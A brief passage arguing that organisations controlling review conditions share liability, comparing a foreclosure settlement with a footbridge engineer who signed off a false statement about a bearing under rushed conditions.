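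Whoever controls the conditions of the review can also be liable. The foreclosure settlement made the companies pay, not only the employees who had signed. By the same logic, the footbridge engineer should be responsible for a false sentence about a bearing they had pushed, and the firm should be responsible if it gave them ten minutes to review the report or software that hid the photographs.
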